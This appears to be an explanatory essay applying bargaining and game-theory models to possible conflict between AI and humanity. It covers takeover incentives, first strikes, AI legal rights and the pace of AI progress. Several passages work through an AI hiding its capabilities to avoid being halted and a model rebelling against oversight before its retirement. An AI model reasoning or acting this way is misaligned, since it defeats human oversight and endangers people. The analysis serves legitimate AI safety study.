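An AI would be in the top tier if it could both win easily and do without people. Mohseni (2026) models both conditions in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* and asks when humans would be better off than they were before AI. In the model, two sides divide resources, and the result depends on leverage, meaning what one side can withhold from the other or inflict on it if they fail to agree. The model does not include a first strike.

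Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. In Mohseni's examples, the human payoff is 1 − e^(−gx), where g is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and g was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises g, so humans can reach the same payoff with a smaller share. They need gx to equal 1, so the share b that makes them as well off as before is 1/g.

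The AI uses its own share to produce whatever it wants. It is fully productive only if humans receive at least a share k, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full amount, where θ measures the AI's independence from humans. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it does not need them.

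Humans may also be able to hurt the AI if the two sides fail to agree. Mohseni measures this harm, c, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce if it had all the resources.

Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it would have if the other side did not exist. For humans, failure can be worse than life before AI, because a powerful AI that has no agreement with them may fight them or take their land and energy. A peaceful agreement that both sides accept can therefore leave humans worse off than if they had never built AI.

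Proposition 1 covers an AI that does not care about humans at all. It has two parts.

1. Some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if θ < 1 − max(k, b).
2. When humans can also impose costs, the AI will prefer a division that leaves humans better off than before AI to a breakdown only if b < 1 − θ + c. If the AI is fully independent, such a division exists if and only if b < c.

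If the AI concedes a share x that keeps humans working, it produces 1 − x of its maximum. If bargaining fails, it produces θ and loses c. It therefore prefers to concede x only when 1 − x > θ − c, or x < 1 − θ + c. Here 1 − θ is what the AI would lose by doing without human help, and c is what it would lose to human resistance. Both losses give humans leverage, and their sum must exceed the share humans need for the AI to prefer conceding it.

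If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a 10% share to be as well off as before. If a 5% share is enough to keep them working, the formula gives the following limits.

| Independence of the AI | Cost humans can impose | Limit on what the AI will concede | Can humans do better than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 15% | Yes |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | No |
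| 95% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 100% | 8% | 8% | No |
| 100% | 12% | 12% | Yes |

A fully independent AI that doesn't care about humans concedes the 10% only if they can otherwise reduce its output by more than 10%. This is a form of deterrence, since the AI would be better off if humans did not exist and gives them this share only to avoid damage. Leverage from being useful had little place in nuclear theory, because neither superpower needed the other's workers.

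A "yes" in the table means only that such an agreement is possible. An AI with enough bargaining power will concede no more than it has to. In the first row, it could offer humans 5%, just enough to keep them working. That would give them a payoff of about 0.39, down from 0.63 before AI. If a breakdown would leave them with half of what they once had, they would do better to accept.

Without leverage, humans depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on the human payoff instead of its own output. If humans need a 10% share, the weight must be above 0.94 when the AI could produce 100 units and above 0.99 when it could produce 1,000. These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but in any units the required weight rises as the AI becomes able to produce more, provided that it always has a use for more resources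 and that this use grows faster than human needs shrink.

### How long the middle could last

An AI might need people for a long time, even if it became better than them at many things. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain more efficient at some tasks for a while, perhaps those that require delicate hands or training data that is hard to collect. They think this advantage will eventually run out, but that trade could continue because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job.

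In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers and spend its own time on primes. Salib and Goldstein admit that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI, unlike Alice, can copy itself to get more work done in the same time.

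Mohseni replies that it is not enough for humans to be useful. In the worked case, the AI must lose more than 10% of its full output without human help, or humans must have some other leverage. Alice's offer is good for Betty only if $300 covers her costs. Comparative advantage also doesn't make humans harder to defeat. An AI that wanted their labour and could safely overpower them might force them to work instead of paying them.

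The middle period could also be short. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI already does much of the engineering behind new AI, which could set off a series of rapid improvements. They also note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

Humans may not notice when an AI leaves the middle tier. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common, a highly capable AI does better to appear weaker, as long as it loses less by hiding its abilities than it can expect to gain. If tests expose half of all attempts at hiding, for example, the loss must be less than half of what the AI gains by continuing to run. A well-meaning AI that values continuing to run would do the same, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it was misaligned. If an AI does hide them successfully,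 humans could miss the last moment when striking first, or threatening to, would still help them.

### Whether it would have a reason to harm us

An AI that does not need humans may also have less reason to hurt them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that AIs without legal rights are at the mercy of whoever controls them, and may feel compelled to act preemptively to secure their existence. An AI that nobody could control would no longer have this motive. Another reply to Carlsmith's post added that a takeover can be easy without being worthwhile, because an AI might grow so rich through lawful trade that conquest would use slightly more resources than it gained.

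Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, humans keep what they had. In that case, his model implies only that the two sides stop benefiting each other. For humans to end up worse off, the AI must want something they have, but it could outbid them for land, energy and materials instead of going to war. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared without any conflict once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But working horses relied on their owners for food and breeding, while humans have lived without AI for their entire history, so the comparison fits only if AI comes to control what people need to live.

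Mohseni explicitly assumes that human leverage falls as AI improves, but this is less certain than the rest of the model. The AI's capability cancels out of Proposition 1, so it affects the result only if greater capability makes the AI more independent or makes the damage humans can do smaller relative to the AI's output. An AI that could do all human work, with robots running the whole supply chain for computing, would no longer depend on people, but new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

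The assumption about damage is also open to doubt. If humans can destroy a fixed 20 units of output, that is 20% of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 2% for one that can produce 1,000. In the worked case, the larger AI would no longer concede the 10% that humans need. However, if resources became 100 times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 1%, and the threat of destroying 20 units would be enough to make the AI concede it. Some kinds of damage also grow with the AI. A total blackout stops all of an AI's output, whether that is 100 units or 1,000, unless the AI has used its greater abilities to secure its own power supply.

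## The view that compromise would leave both sides better off than attack

An AI that gives humans a share of resources only to avoid damage, as in Mohseni's model, has in effect made a bargain with them. Some writers think such bargains would usually leave both sides better off than war. Besides keeping peace on present terms or ruining each other, AI and humanity could divide resources, trade, share control, or fight a limited war and then settle. A rational side attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking than under the best of these alternatives, so anyone who predicts war has to explain why the two sides would fail to agree.

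### What a war is worth

Goldstein borrows a model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. A wins with probability p. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Together they can expect only 1 − d from a war, while in peace they have the full 1 to divide. Both prefer a peaceful division if A's share, x, satisfies

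p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The two limits are d apart, whatever the odds of winning. So if war would destroy anything, both sides would prefer some division to war.

Suppose AI and humanity are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the resources from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each between 40% and 60%. Now suppose the AI is 99% sure to win and the war would destroy only 1%. The AI expects 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, from fighting, and humans expect 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%. Both sides can still do better with a bargain, but it would leave humans with only about 1% to 2%.

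| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Human shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% to 2% |

A compromise can be better than war and still be bad for humans. Humans control nearly everything today, so in the last row they would have to give up about 98% of it to keep the peace. That might be tolerable if AI made the economy much larger, since 2% of an economy a hundred times the size of today's is twice what humans have now, but the model doesn't guarantee such growth. The third row is better for humans. Even though they are almost certain to lose a war, they could still get up to a fifth of everything if the war would be destructive enough.

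The two sides also have to roughly agree on the odds. Suppose again that war would destroy 20%, but that the AI puts its own chance of winning at 80% while humans put theirs at 50%. The AI will insist on at least 64% and humans on at least 40%, and no deal can give them both that much because the total is 104%. With a war this destructive, a deal is possible as long as the two estimates add up to less than 125%. If war would destroy only 1%, they must add up to less than about 101%, so even a slight disagreement can prevent a deal.

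Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree widely about their chances of winning. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between AI and humans to learn from. The two sides might interpret the same evidence differently, and either might bluff. Humans who think of AI as a docile tool might put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no need to bargain.

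Goldstein's version of the model leaves out first-strike advantage, because p is the same whoever attacks. Suppose two equal sides face a war that would destroy 20% of the pot. If whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 48% of the pot to each side, and an even split still satisfies both. If the first striker wins 70% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 56% to each, and no split can give both sides that much. Compromise fails once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. In the lopsided case, where the AI wins 99% of the time by striking first, bargaining fails if humans would have more than about a 2% chance by striking first themselves. Schelling's problem therefore remains, because compromise works only where the advantage of surprise is small compared with the damage a war would do.

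### Takeover compared with lawful work

In a reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett compares violent takeover with gaining power lawfully and argues that even a badly misaligned AI might not want a war. An AI that tries to take over must spend resources on the war, and everyone whose goals it threatens, including other AIs, has a reason to resist. Someone may discover its plans early or catch it recruiting allies. If it loses, humans may shut it down for good. It could instead ask for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and spend the proceeds on whatever it wants.

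Barnett's example in *Consider granting AIs freedom* is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or kills, humans may imprison or deactivate it, and then it can't make paperclips. If it can own property and trade, it can buy them instead. Barnett adds that a difference in values can't be enough to cause violence, because his own values differ at least partly from almost everyone else's, yet other people have not violently disempowered him.

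But people live among rough equals whose work they need. *AGI & War*, a post responding to a similar argument by the economist Garett Jones, points out that most of the value of production now goes to human labour, and less to natural resources and physical capital. A conqueror who kills the population therefore destroys most of the prize. If AI did the work instead, killing people would destroy much less of the value. In Fearon's model, d would fall, and so would the most that humans could bargain for.

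A reader of Barnett's post objected that an AI with legal rights would still look for profitable crimes. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. Fearon's model implies that both sides would do better if humans paid the AI not to release the pandemic. The reader calls this extortion, and notes that the same AI or another one could make a larger demand five minutes later. Also, an AI that could gain from a secret attack may be unable to threaten one openly.

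Barnett thinks a well-chosen set of rights would give the great majority of misaligned AIs, though not necessarily all, a reason to stay within the law. On the figures above, an AI no longer benefits from causing the pandemic once the chance of getting caught exceeds 50%, so his argument is much stronger for crimes that humans can detect and trace.

### Why contracts might work where a right to exist does not

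Salib and Goldstein ask which legal rights would give AIs enough of a stake in peace. An obvious candidate is a right not to be shut down, deleted or retrained. In their original game, where each side either attacks or ignores the other, an AI that fails to defend itself gets nothing. With this right it would get something, though perhaps not much, because a company barred from deleting an old AI could still "starve" it by giving nearly all its computers to a successor. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the human attack in the game with exploitation, which means making AIs work mostly for human goals.

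| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs obey | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

Exploited AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone, so they exploit them. This peaceful outcome is the only equilibrium.

It is also fragile, because the AIs would do better to attack if humans became kinder and left them alone. The result also depends on the figures. If a successful one-sided attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for them. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring the AIs, so humans would stop exploiting the AIs, and the AIs would attack.

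A deeper problem is that humans lose whatever the right gives the AIs, so humans will always be tempted to revoke it. An AI that expects this has the same incentives as it did without the right.

Both parties gain from a contract. Salib and Goldstein have ordinary deals in mind, in which humans might provide some computing power and the AI might design a vaccine in return. They don't mean a single contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, which no court could enforce because no court would remain after a side successfully broke it.

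Each deal is a separate game. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If neither performs, each gets 1. Without a court, a party that cheats while the other performs gets 5 and its victim gets 0, so both cheat and the deal never happens. With a court that orders compensation, a one-sided breach leaves each party with 2, so keeping the agreement is better whatever the other party does.

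A successful attack brings 5,000, and each round of trade brings each side 3. But an attack can happen only once and ends all trade. Without one, deals can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 rounds each side has gained 5,001. Over a long enough period, the choice becomes the following.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

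This is an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. In the original prisoner's dilemma, each side gained by attacking even a peaceful opponent. Rights remove that incentive, but a side may still attack because it fears the other will. The more trade is worth above 5,000, the more risk of attack a side can accept before attacking becomes the better choice. If trade is worth 5,001, a side does better to attack once it sees more than about a 0.1% chance that the other will. At 6,000 the threshold is 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 83%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for humans to exploit. Because humans would be giving up a benefit, this would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

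The model may make trade look better than it is, because it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth γ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000, and the AI would do better to attack. This matters less if a round is a deal that takes a few seconds, because a patient AI would then hardly discount from one round to the next.

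A more important assumption is that the attacker's payoff stays at 5,000. An AI that had defeated humanity could keep producing things. If it could make 2 a round alone, trade would earn it only 1 more per round than conquest, and would need more than 5,000 rounds to overtake it. If it could make 3 alone, trade would never catch up. The remedy therefore works only while humans can offer something the AI can't produce as efficiently without them.

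Salib and Goldstein think that whether compromise would leave both sides better off than attack depends partly on what the AI is short of. An AI limited by its supply of computer chips could hire people in exchange for energy, food or medicine, because people don't need advanced chips to live. An AI limited by energy would compete with humans for something they need, and might seize the power stations and let people starve. Trade in existing resources alone would keep the peace only until each side had what it wanted.

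Some evidence from human conflicts supports this idea. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these cases differ from a conflict between AI and humanity because neither group could replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

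Property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter an AI with savings, though not one that already expects deletion. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* extends this to AIs that could easily rob humans. It argues that once expropriation becomes normal, every owner has to fear being next, so AIs with property would have a reason to protect everyone's. AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) claims that AIs would not kill or steal from humans because this would undermine a system that is extremely valuable to them. The argument fails if AIs can agree on a rule that protects only AIs. The interview also covers the British settlers in Tasmania, who took the Aboriginal people's land without making property among themselves insecure.

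### Outcomes between peace and ruin

Nuclear strategists usually assumed that war would ruin both sides if the victim could retaliate. A conflict with AI could end in several other ways, and each changes how tempting it is to strike first or how bad it is to be struck. Schelling's basic game can show the direction of the change if the attacker's gain, h, and the victim's loss, L, are allowed to differ. Peace is still worth 1 and a mutual attack 0. The condition for waiting then becomes

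P < (1 − h) / (1 − h + L).

If h and L are both 0.5, a side can tolerate a 50% chance that the other will attack, as before. The other figures here are only illustrations.

| Side and what it expects | h | L | Chance of attack it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, in the basic game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| AI that would win an intact world | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Humans who expect extinction if struck | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
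| Humans who expect to survive without power | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| AI that expects humans to store its weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| AI that expects containment | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Humans who could contain the AI and use its work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |

A nuclear attacker would destroy much of what it might hope to gain. An AI might have weapons that kill people but leave factories, power stations and data centres intact, which would make striking first more attractive to it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could counter this with a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Losing these chips might matter a great deal to the AI and less to humans, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware.

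An AI could also take power permanently and leave humans alive. For humans this is less bad than extinction, so they have a little less reason to strike first out of fear. But the AI may have more reason to attack. An AI that wants human labour, or that objects to killing, gains more from a takeover that people survive. Humans who expect to survive may also surrender sooner, which makes the takeover easier. How much this possibility should reduce humans' fear depends on the life the AI would leave them, which could be anything from comfortable to miserable.

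Shutting an AI down need not destroy it. If its developers keep its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, someone could run the same AI again later. The AI then has less to fear from being struck first, but also less to fear from a failed rebellion.

In Saklakov's example, an AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown at each step needed about a 51% chance of success before rebellion became the better choice. Suppose storage is worth 20 units to the AI because humans may run it again. If humans store every AI they shut down, including rebels, both shutdown and failed rebellion become less bad for the AI. These two effects almost cancel, and it still needs about a 51% chance. If humans store only AIs that have not rebelled and delete the rest, it needs about 61%. A promise to keep weights therefore discourages rebellion mainly if it excludes AIs that rebel. It does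 not deter an AI whose goal is to finish a task this year, or one that expects humans to retrain it before they run it again.

Finally, humans could keep an AI running under tight restrictions. An AI that expects containment instead of deletion has less reason to strike first. The exploited AI in Salib and Goldstein's game is in a similar position, with a payoff of 1,500 where an AI without rights would get nothing. But containment gives humans more reason to move first, because they keep the AI's work. In the same game, they get 3,500 from exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 from leaving it alone. Containment also leaves them with an opponent that may try again, so their victory lasts only while they keep it contained.

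### Keeping a war limited

Even if bargaining failed, the two sides might fight for better terms without trying to destroy each other. Goldstein doubts that they could keep such a war limited. He describes the choice as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game.

| | Humans wage total war | Humans wage limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI wages total war | 0.1 each | AI 0.3, humans 0 |
| AI wages limited war | AI 0, humans 0.3 | 0.4 each |

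Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to wage total war does better to wage total war itself. Each side therefore needs some way to know where the other will stop.

Schelling thought that opponents often reach a compromise without talking, by settling on a focal point, an option that stands out to both. People who have to pick the same positive number without communicating tend to pick 1. In war, coastlines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons can be focal points. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's territory. Such a limit is easier to keep if it applies to both sides, because each can then answer a violation in kind. A country spares the enemy's cities partly because the enemy could attack its own cities in return.

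Goldstein argues that many of these limits may have no counterpart in a conflict with AI. If any AI can do military work, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for AI sparing human civilians. AI may have no territory, and its data centres may be in human cities, where humans could not be sure of attacking them without killing their own people. Biological weapons may not harm AI, and AI may not see nuclear weapons as a different kind of threat from other weapons.

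Goldstein's remedies would deliberately create the missing similarities. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, and humans could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that the nuclear powers publish price lists for the destruction of cities. In Goldstein's version, each human city might correspond to a particular cluster of computers.

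Some limits might be based on existing physical places that both sides can identify, such as data centres and chip factories. An AI's stored weights could also be treated like civilian lives, with humans agreeing not to delete them as long as AI spares people. But an AI with hidden copies elsewhere would lose little if humans broke the agreement, while humans could not restore the people killed if the AI broke it.

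### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Two sides might not stick to a division even if both prefer it to war. This is a commitment problem. Suppose the two equal sides in the example agree to split everything evenly, and a surprise attack would succeed 70% of the time. Either side could then raise its expected share from 50% to 56% by attacking first. Each knows this about the other, so neither can rely on the deal, although both would lose if their distrust led to war. An AI that expects to grow stronger also has a reason to renegotiate later.

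Salib and Goldstein propose breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side risks much at a time and courts can deal with any breach. This works for vaccines and computing time, but some of the most important disputes are about power itself. In Goldstein's example, humans might offer an AI property and legal protection if it accepted a reliable off-switch. Accepting would leave the AI with less power to make humans keep their side of the bargain. If humans gave up the off-switch instead, they would have the same problem with the AI.

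## What changes when the two sides are unequal

An off-switch gives humans a power over AI that AI does not have over them. Schelling's basic game leaves out differences like this because it gives both sides the same payoffs. In a footnote, however, Schelling gave a more general condition for players with different things to lose.

### When unequal sides attack

Each side can make two mistakes. It can attack a rival that would have left it alone, which costs it the difference between peace and a successful first strike. It can also hold back when the rival attacks, which costs it the difference between fighting from the start and being struck unprepared. Schelling compares these costs with the odds of an attack, meaning the chance that the rival attacks divided by the chance that it doesn't. A side does better to wait as long as

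P / (1 − P) < (cost of attacking wrongly) / (cost of wrongly holding back).

The theory does not require the two sides to be equal, because its condition never compares their payoffs. Each side's limit depends on its own two losses. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | 1 |
| This side attacks, the other waits | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Both attack | 0.3 | 0.2 |
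| This side waits, the other attacks | −10 | 0 |
| Cost of attacking wrongly | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost of wrongly holding back | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of attack above which it attacks | about 2% | about 33% |

Humans could lose everything by waiting too long, but they lose only the benefits of AI by shutting down a harmless one, so they attack at a much lower level of suspicion. If they thought being struck was ten times worse, at −100 instead of −10, the highest risk they could tolerate would fall to about 0.2%. Dependence on AI raises the limit. If being struck stayed at −10 but they lost 0.5 instead of 0.2 by shutting the AI down, they could tolerate a risk of nearly 5%.

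As in the equal game, both sides attack if either one is over its limit. Suppose humans see a 5% chance of an unprovoked AI attack, while the AI sees only a 1% chance of an unprovoked human attack. Waiting is worth 0.45 to humans and attacking is worth about 0.78, so they attack. The AI foresees this and fights, because fighting gets it 0.2 and waiting gets it nothing. Humans end up with 0.3, less than the 0.45 they could have expected if both sides had held back.

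Schelling's advice about giving up surprise also works here. If humans could not shut the AI down without warning it, an attack would bring them only 0.3, the same as an open fight. Their limit would rise from about 2% to about 6%, so at 5% they would wait. An AI that could see this would have no need to strike in self-defence. The drawback is that humans would also lack surprise if they needed to stop the AI.

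### When fear gives no reason to strike

The AI in this example fights only because it gains something by fighting. If humans could switch it off just as easily whether or not it resisted, its payoff would be 0 either way. It would then lose nothing by wrongly holding back, and even knowing for certain that an attack was coming would give it no reason to strike first. The weak systems that Salib and Goldstein exclude from their game are roughly in this position. An AI too strong for humans to hurt also has no reason to strike out of fear.

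The same applies to humans. In the figures below, everything stays as before except what humans get if both sides attack.

| Human payoff if both attack | Cost of wrongly holding back | Chance of AI attack humans can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 2% |
| −5 | 5 | 4% |
| −9 | 1 | 17% |
| −9.9 | 0.1 | 67% |
| −10 | 0 | Any |

The more hopeless it is to fight back, the less reason humans have to strike out of fear. Fear is most dangerous when a side is vulnerable but can still save itself by acting.

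However, each side in the game chooses only once. Humans who would lose any fight next year might still be able to shut the AI down today, which gives them a motive to act preventively.

### What each side can know about the other

These limits are useful only to a side that can estimate the chance of attack and its own payoffs. An AI that overrated its strength, and valued a first strike at 1.1 instead of 0.9, would attack even if it did not fear being attacked. Overconfidence could instead make humans slower to strike first. If they wrongly believed that they could recover quickly from an AI attack, and valued being struck at −1 instead of −10, they would tolerate a 13% risk of attack and wait through dangers that should have alarmed them.

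Goldstein expects such errors to be common. Besides the lack of useful tests and of any earlier war between AI and humans, he gives five reasons why an AI's strength would be hard to judge:

- The fighting might be digital, over access to information or control of parts of the internet, and there have been few conflicts of this kind.
- Weapons that work on people may do nothing to software, so experience with them may not carry over.
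- AI systems find their own strategies during training, and researchers have little insight into how they work.
- An AI that behaves predictably in tests may behave quite differently in a new situation.
- AI can make decisions far faster than people, and nobody knows how much that would help it to win.

Two sides can both be unsure and still agree on the odds, so uncertainty doesn't cause war by itself. But it adds to the disagreement Goldstein expects, because a bluff is harder to see through when nobody knows what an AI can do. His remedies include better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games involving AI, and AI systems that reason about evidence the way humans do.

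Humans also have an advantage that no Cold War government had, because they can test their opponent repeatedly. They can copy an AI, place the copies in invented crises, and record how often the copies attack. If the AI behaves in real use as it does in tests, about 150 varied tests without an attack would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an attack in such a crisis is below 2%.

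The result means little if the AI can recognise a test, or if it hides its abilities because it expects humans to halt it, as in Mohseni's model. But an AI that cannot tell tests from reality has a further reason to wait. Suppose half of its apparent chances to attack are tests, and attacking in a test gets it shut down. The average value to it of a first strike against humans who are waiting then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the AI's limit rises from 33% to 73%.

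The access that lets humans inspect an AI also lets them retrain it, so the AI may see a close inspection as preparation for an attack. The AI cannot inspect humans in return. It may have read a great deal about them, but it can't run copies of its developers to find out whether they would keep a promise. Schelling assumed that each side knew how likely the other was to attack without cause, but here humans may be the only side able to find out.

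Experts can remain unsure even with good access to evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public knows less than either organisation.

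### Why a declining side may want war now

Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, they could still fight if they expected the odds to change. The declining side can get a good bargain today, but it knows the other side will demand better terms once stronger. Goldstein thinks this is a serious danger between humans and AI. The rising side may also foresee an attack by the declining side and strike first.

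A calculation with invented figures shows when bargaining fails. Suppose humans and AI have resources worth 1 to divide each year, and each side values next year's resources at 90% of this year's. The resources from all years are then worth 10 in total. A war would permanently destroy 20% of this, and the winner would keep the rest. If humans have a 70% chance of winning now, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to them.

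Now suppose humans' chance of winning will fall to 10% by next year. War will then be worth only 0.8 to them, so the AI won't need to offer them more than that. Even if it gave them everything this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. Humans therefore do better to fight now, whatever the AI offers this year.

If their chance falls by only 5 percentage points a year, war next year will still be worth 5.2 to them, or 4.68 in today's terms. The AI can make up the difference between that and the value of fighting now by leaving them 92% of this year's resources. Their chance can still fall to the same 10% after twelve years without a war, though by then the AI may leave them with very little. In this example, humans who start with a 70% chance will accept a fall of up to about 6 points in the first year without going to war. If they were certain to win today, they would accept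 only about 3, because they would have more to lose by waiting.

Goldstein cites Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) for the point that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift in power. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and they leave the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach a settlement. One of Goldstein's examples of a preventive attack is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could use it to develop nuclear weapons.

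Surprise attack can be seen as an extreme case of the same problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe a first-strike advantage as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power, because a side that doesn't use the advantage loses it to the opponent. On this view, preventive and preemptive attacks differ mainly in how soon the shift will come.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the balance to move towards AI. Models improve in a fairly predictable way as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and more such jumps would shift the balance abruptly. AI also increasingly helps build better AI, so each improvement could speed up the next.

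Rising states can sometimes calm their rivals by limiting their own growth. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) mentions demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes, and asks why states don't always avoid war this way. An AI might also offer to limit its growth, but Goldstein sees a difficulty if it wants to improve itself. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement shifts a little power to the AI, which leaves it better placed to demand more.

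Unlike the Soviet Union, AI is built by its potential opponent. Humans who fear losing their lead can stop making AI stronger without going to war. In Mohseni's model, they do this whenever they expect worse terms later than they have now. Stopping may hurt both sides, because a more capable AI could have made both better off. If the AI could commit in advance to a fair division, humans would halt its progress only when continuing could not make both sides better off. They would need to get this commitment early, since a much stronger AI might be able to escape it.

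### When the AI is the declining side

Goldstein treats AI as the rising side, which makes sense for AI as a whole, but a particular model may be the declining side. Its developers are already working on a more capable successor, and once that is ready they may retire the old model or use the new one to guard against it. So the old model's best chance of a successful attack could come early in its life.

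Suppose the AI in Saklakov's example also knows that its developers will retire it after twenty steps. Staying under oversight is then worth about 16.6 units instead of 50.3, so the AI gains by rebelling if its chance of success is above 17%, rather than 51%. An AI with a 40% chance would otherwise have stayed under oversight for good, but now it gains by rebelling before its retirement.

The best time for the AI to attack depends on whether its chances of success change. If they stay at 40%, it does best to work until the last moment and then attack. If they fall by half a percentage point at each step, perhaps because newer models are improving the security of its computers, it does best to attack at once, whereas an AI that expects to grow stronger waits.

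The motive applies only to an AI that cares about what happens after its retirement and does not regard its successor's achievements as its own. Such an AI might have little time before it is retired. OpenAI has released data on 13 models that it trained over about four years, or roughly one every four months.

Humans and an individual AI could therefore both believe that their position was getting worse, humans relative to AI in general and the AI relative to newer models. Slower AI development would weaken both sides' motive to strike first, because humans would lose their lead more slowly and each model would have longer before its replacement arrived.

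### How fast AI is improving

Some striking recent evidence about pace concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Developers measure it after a model has learned to predict text and before they train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and proposed using the measure as a basis for shared safety standards among developers.

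*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that pretraining loss measured on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the same conclusion, though its findings are less dramatic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

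The sevenfold figure may exaggerate the underlying change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem and got two years of ordinary progress at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits testing the models on a small amount of text.

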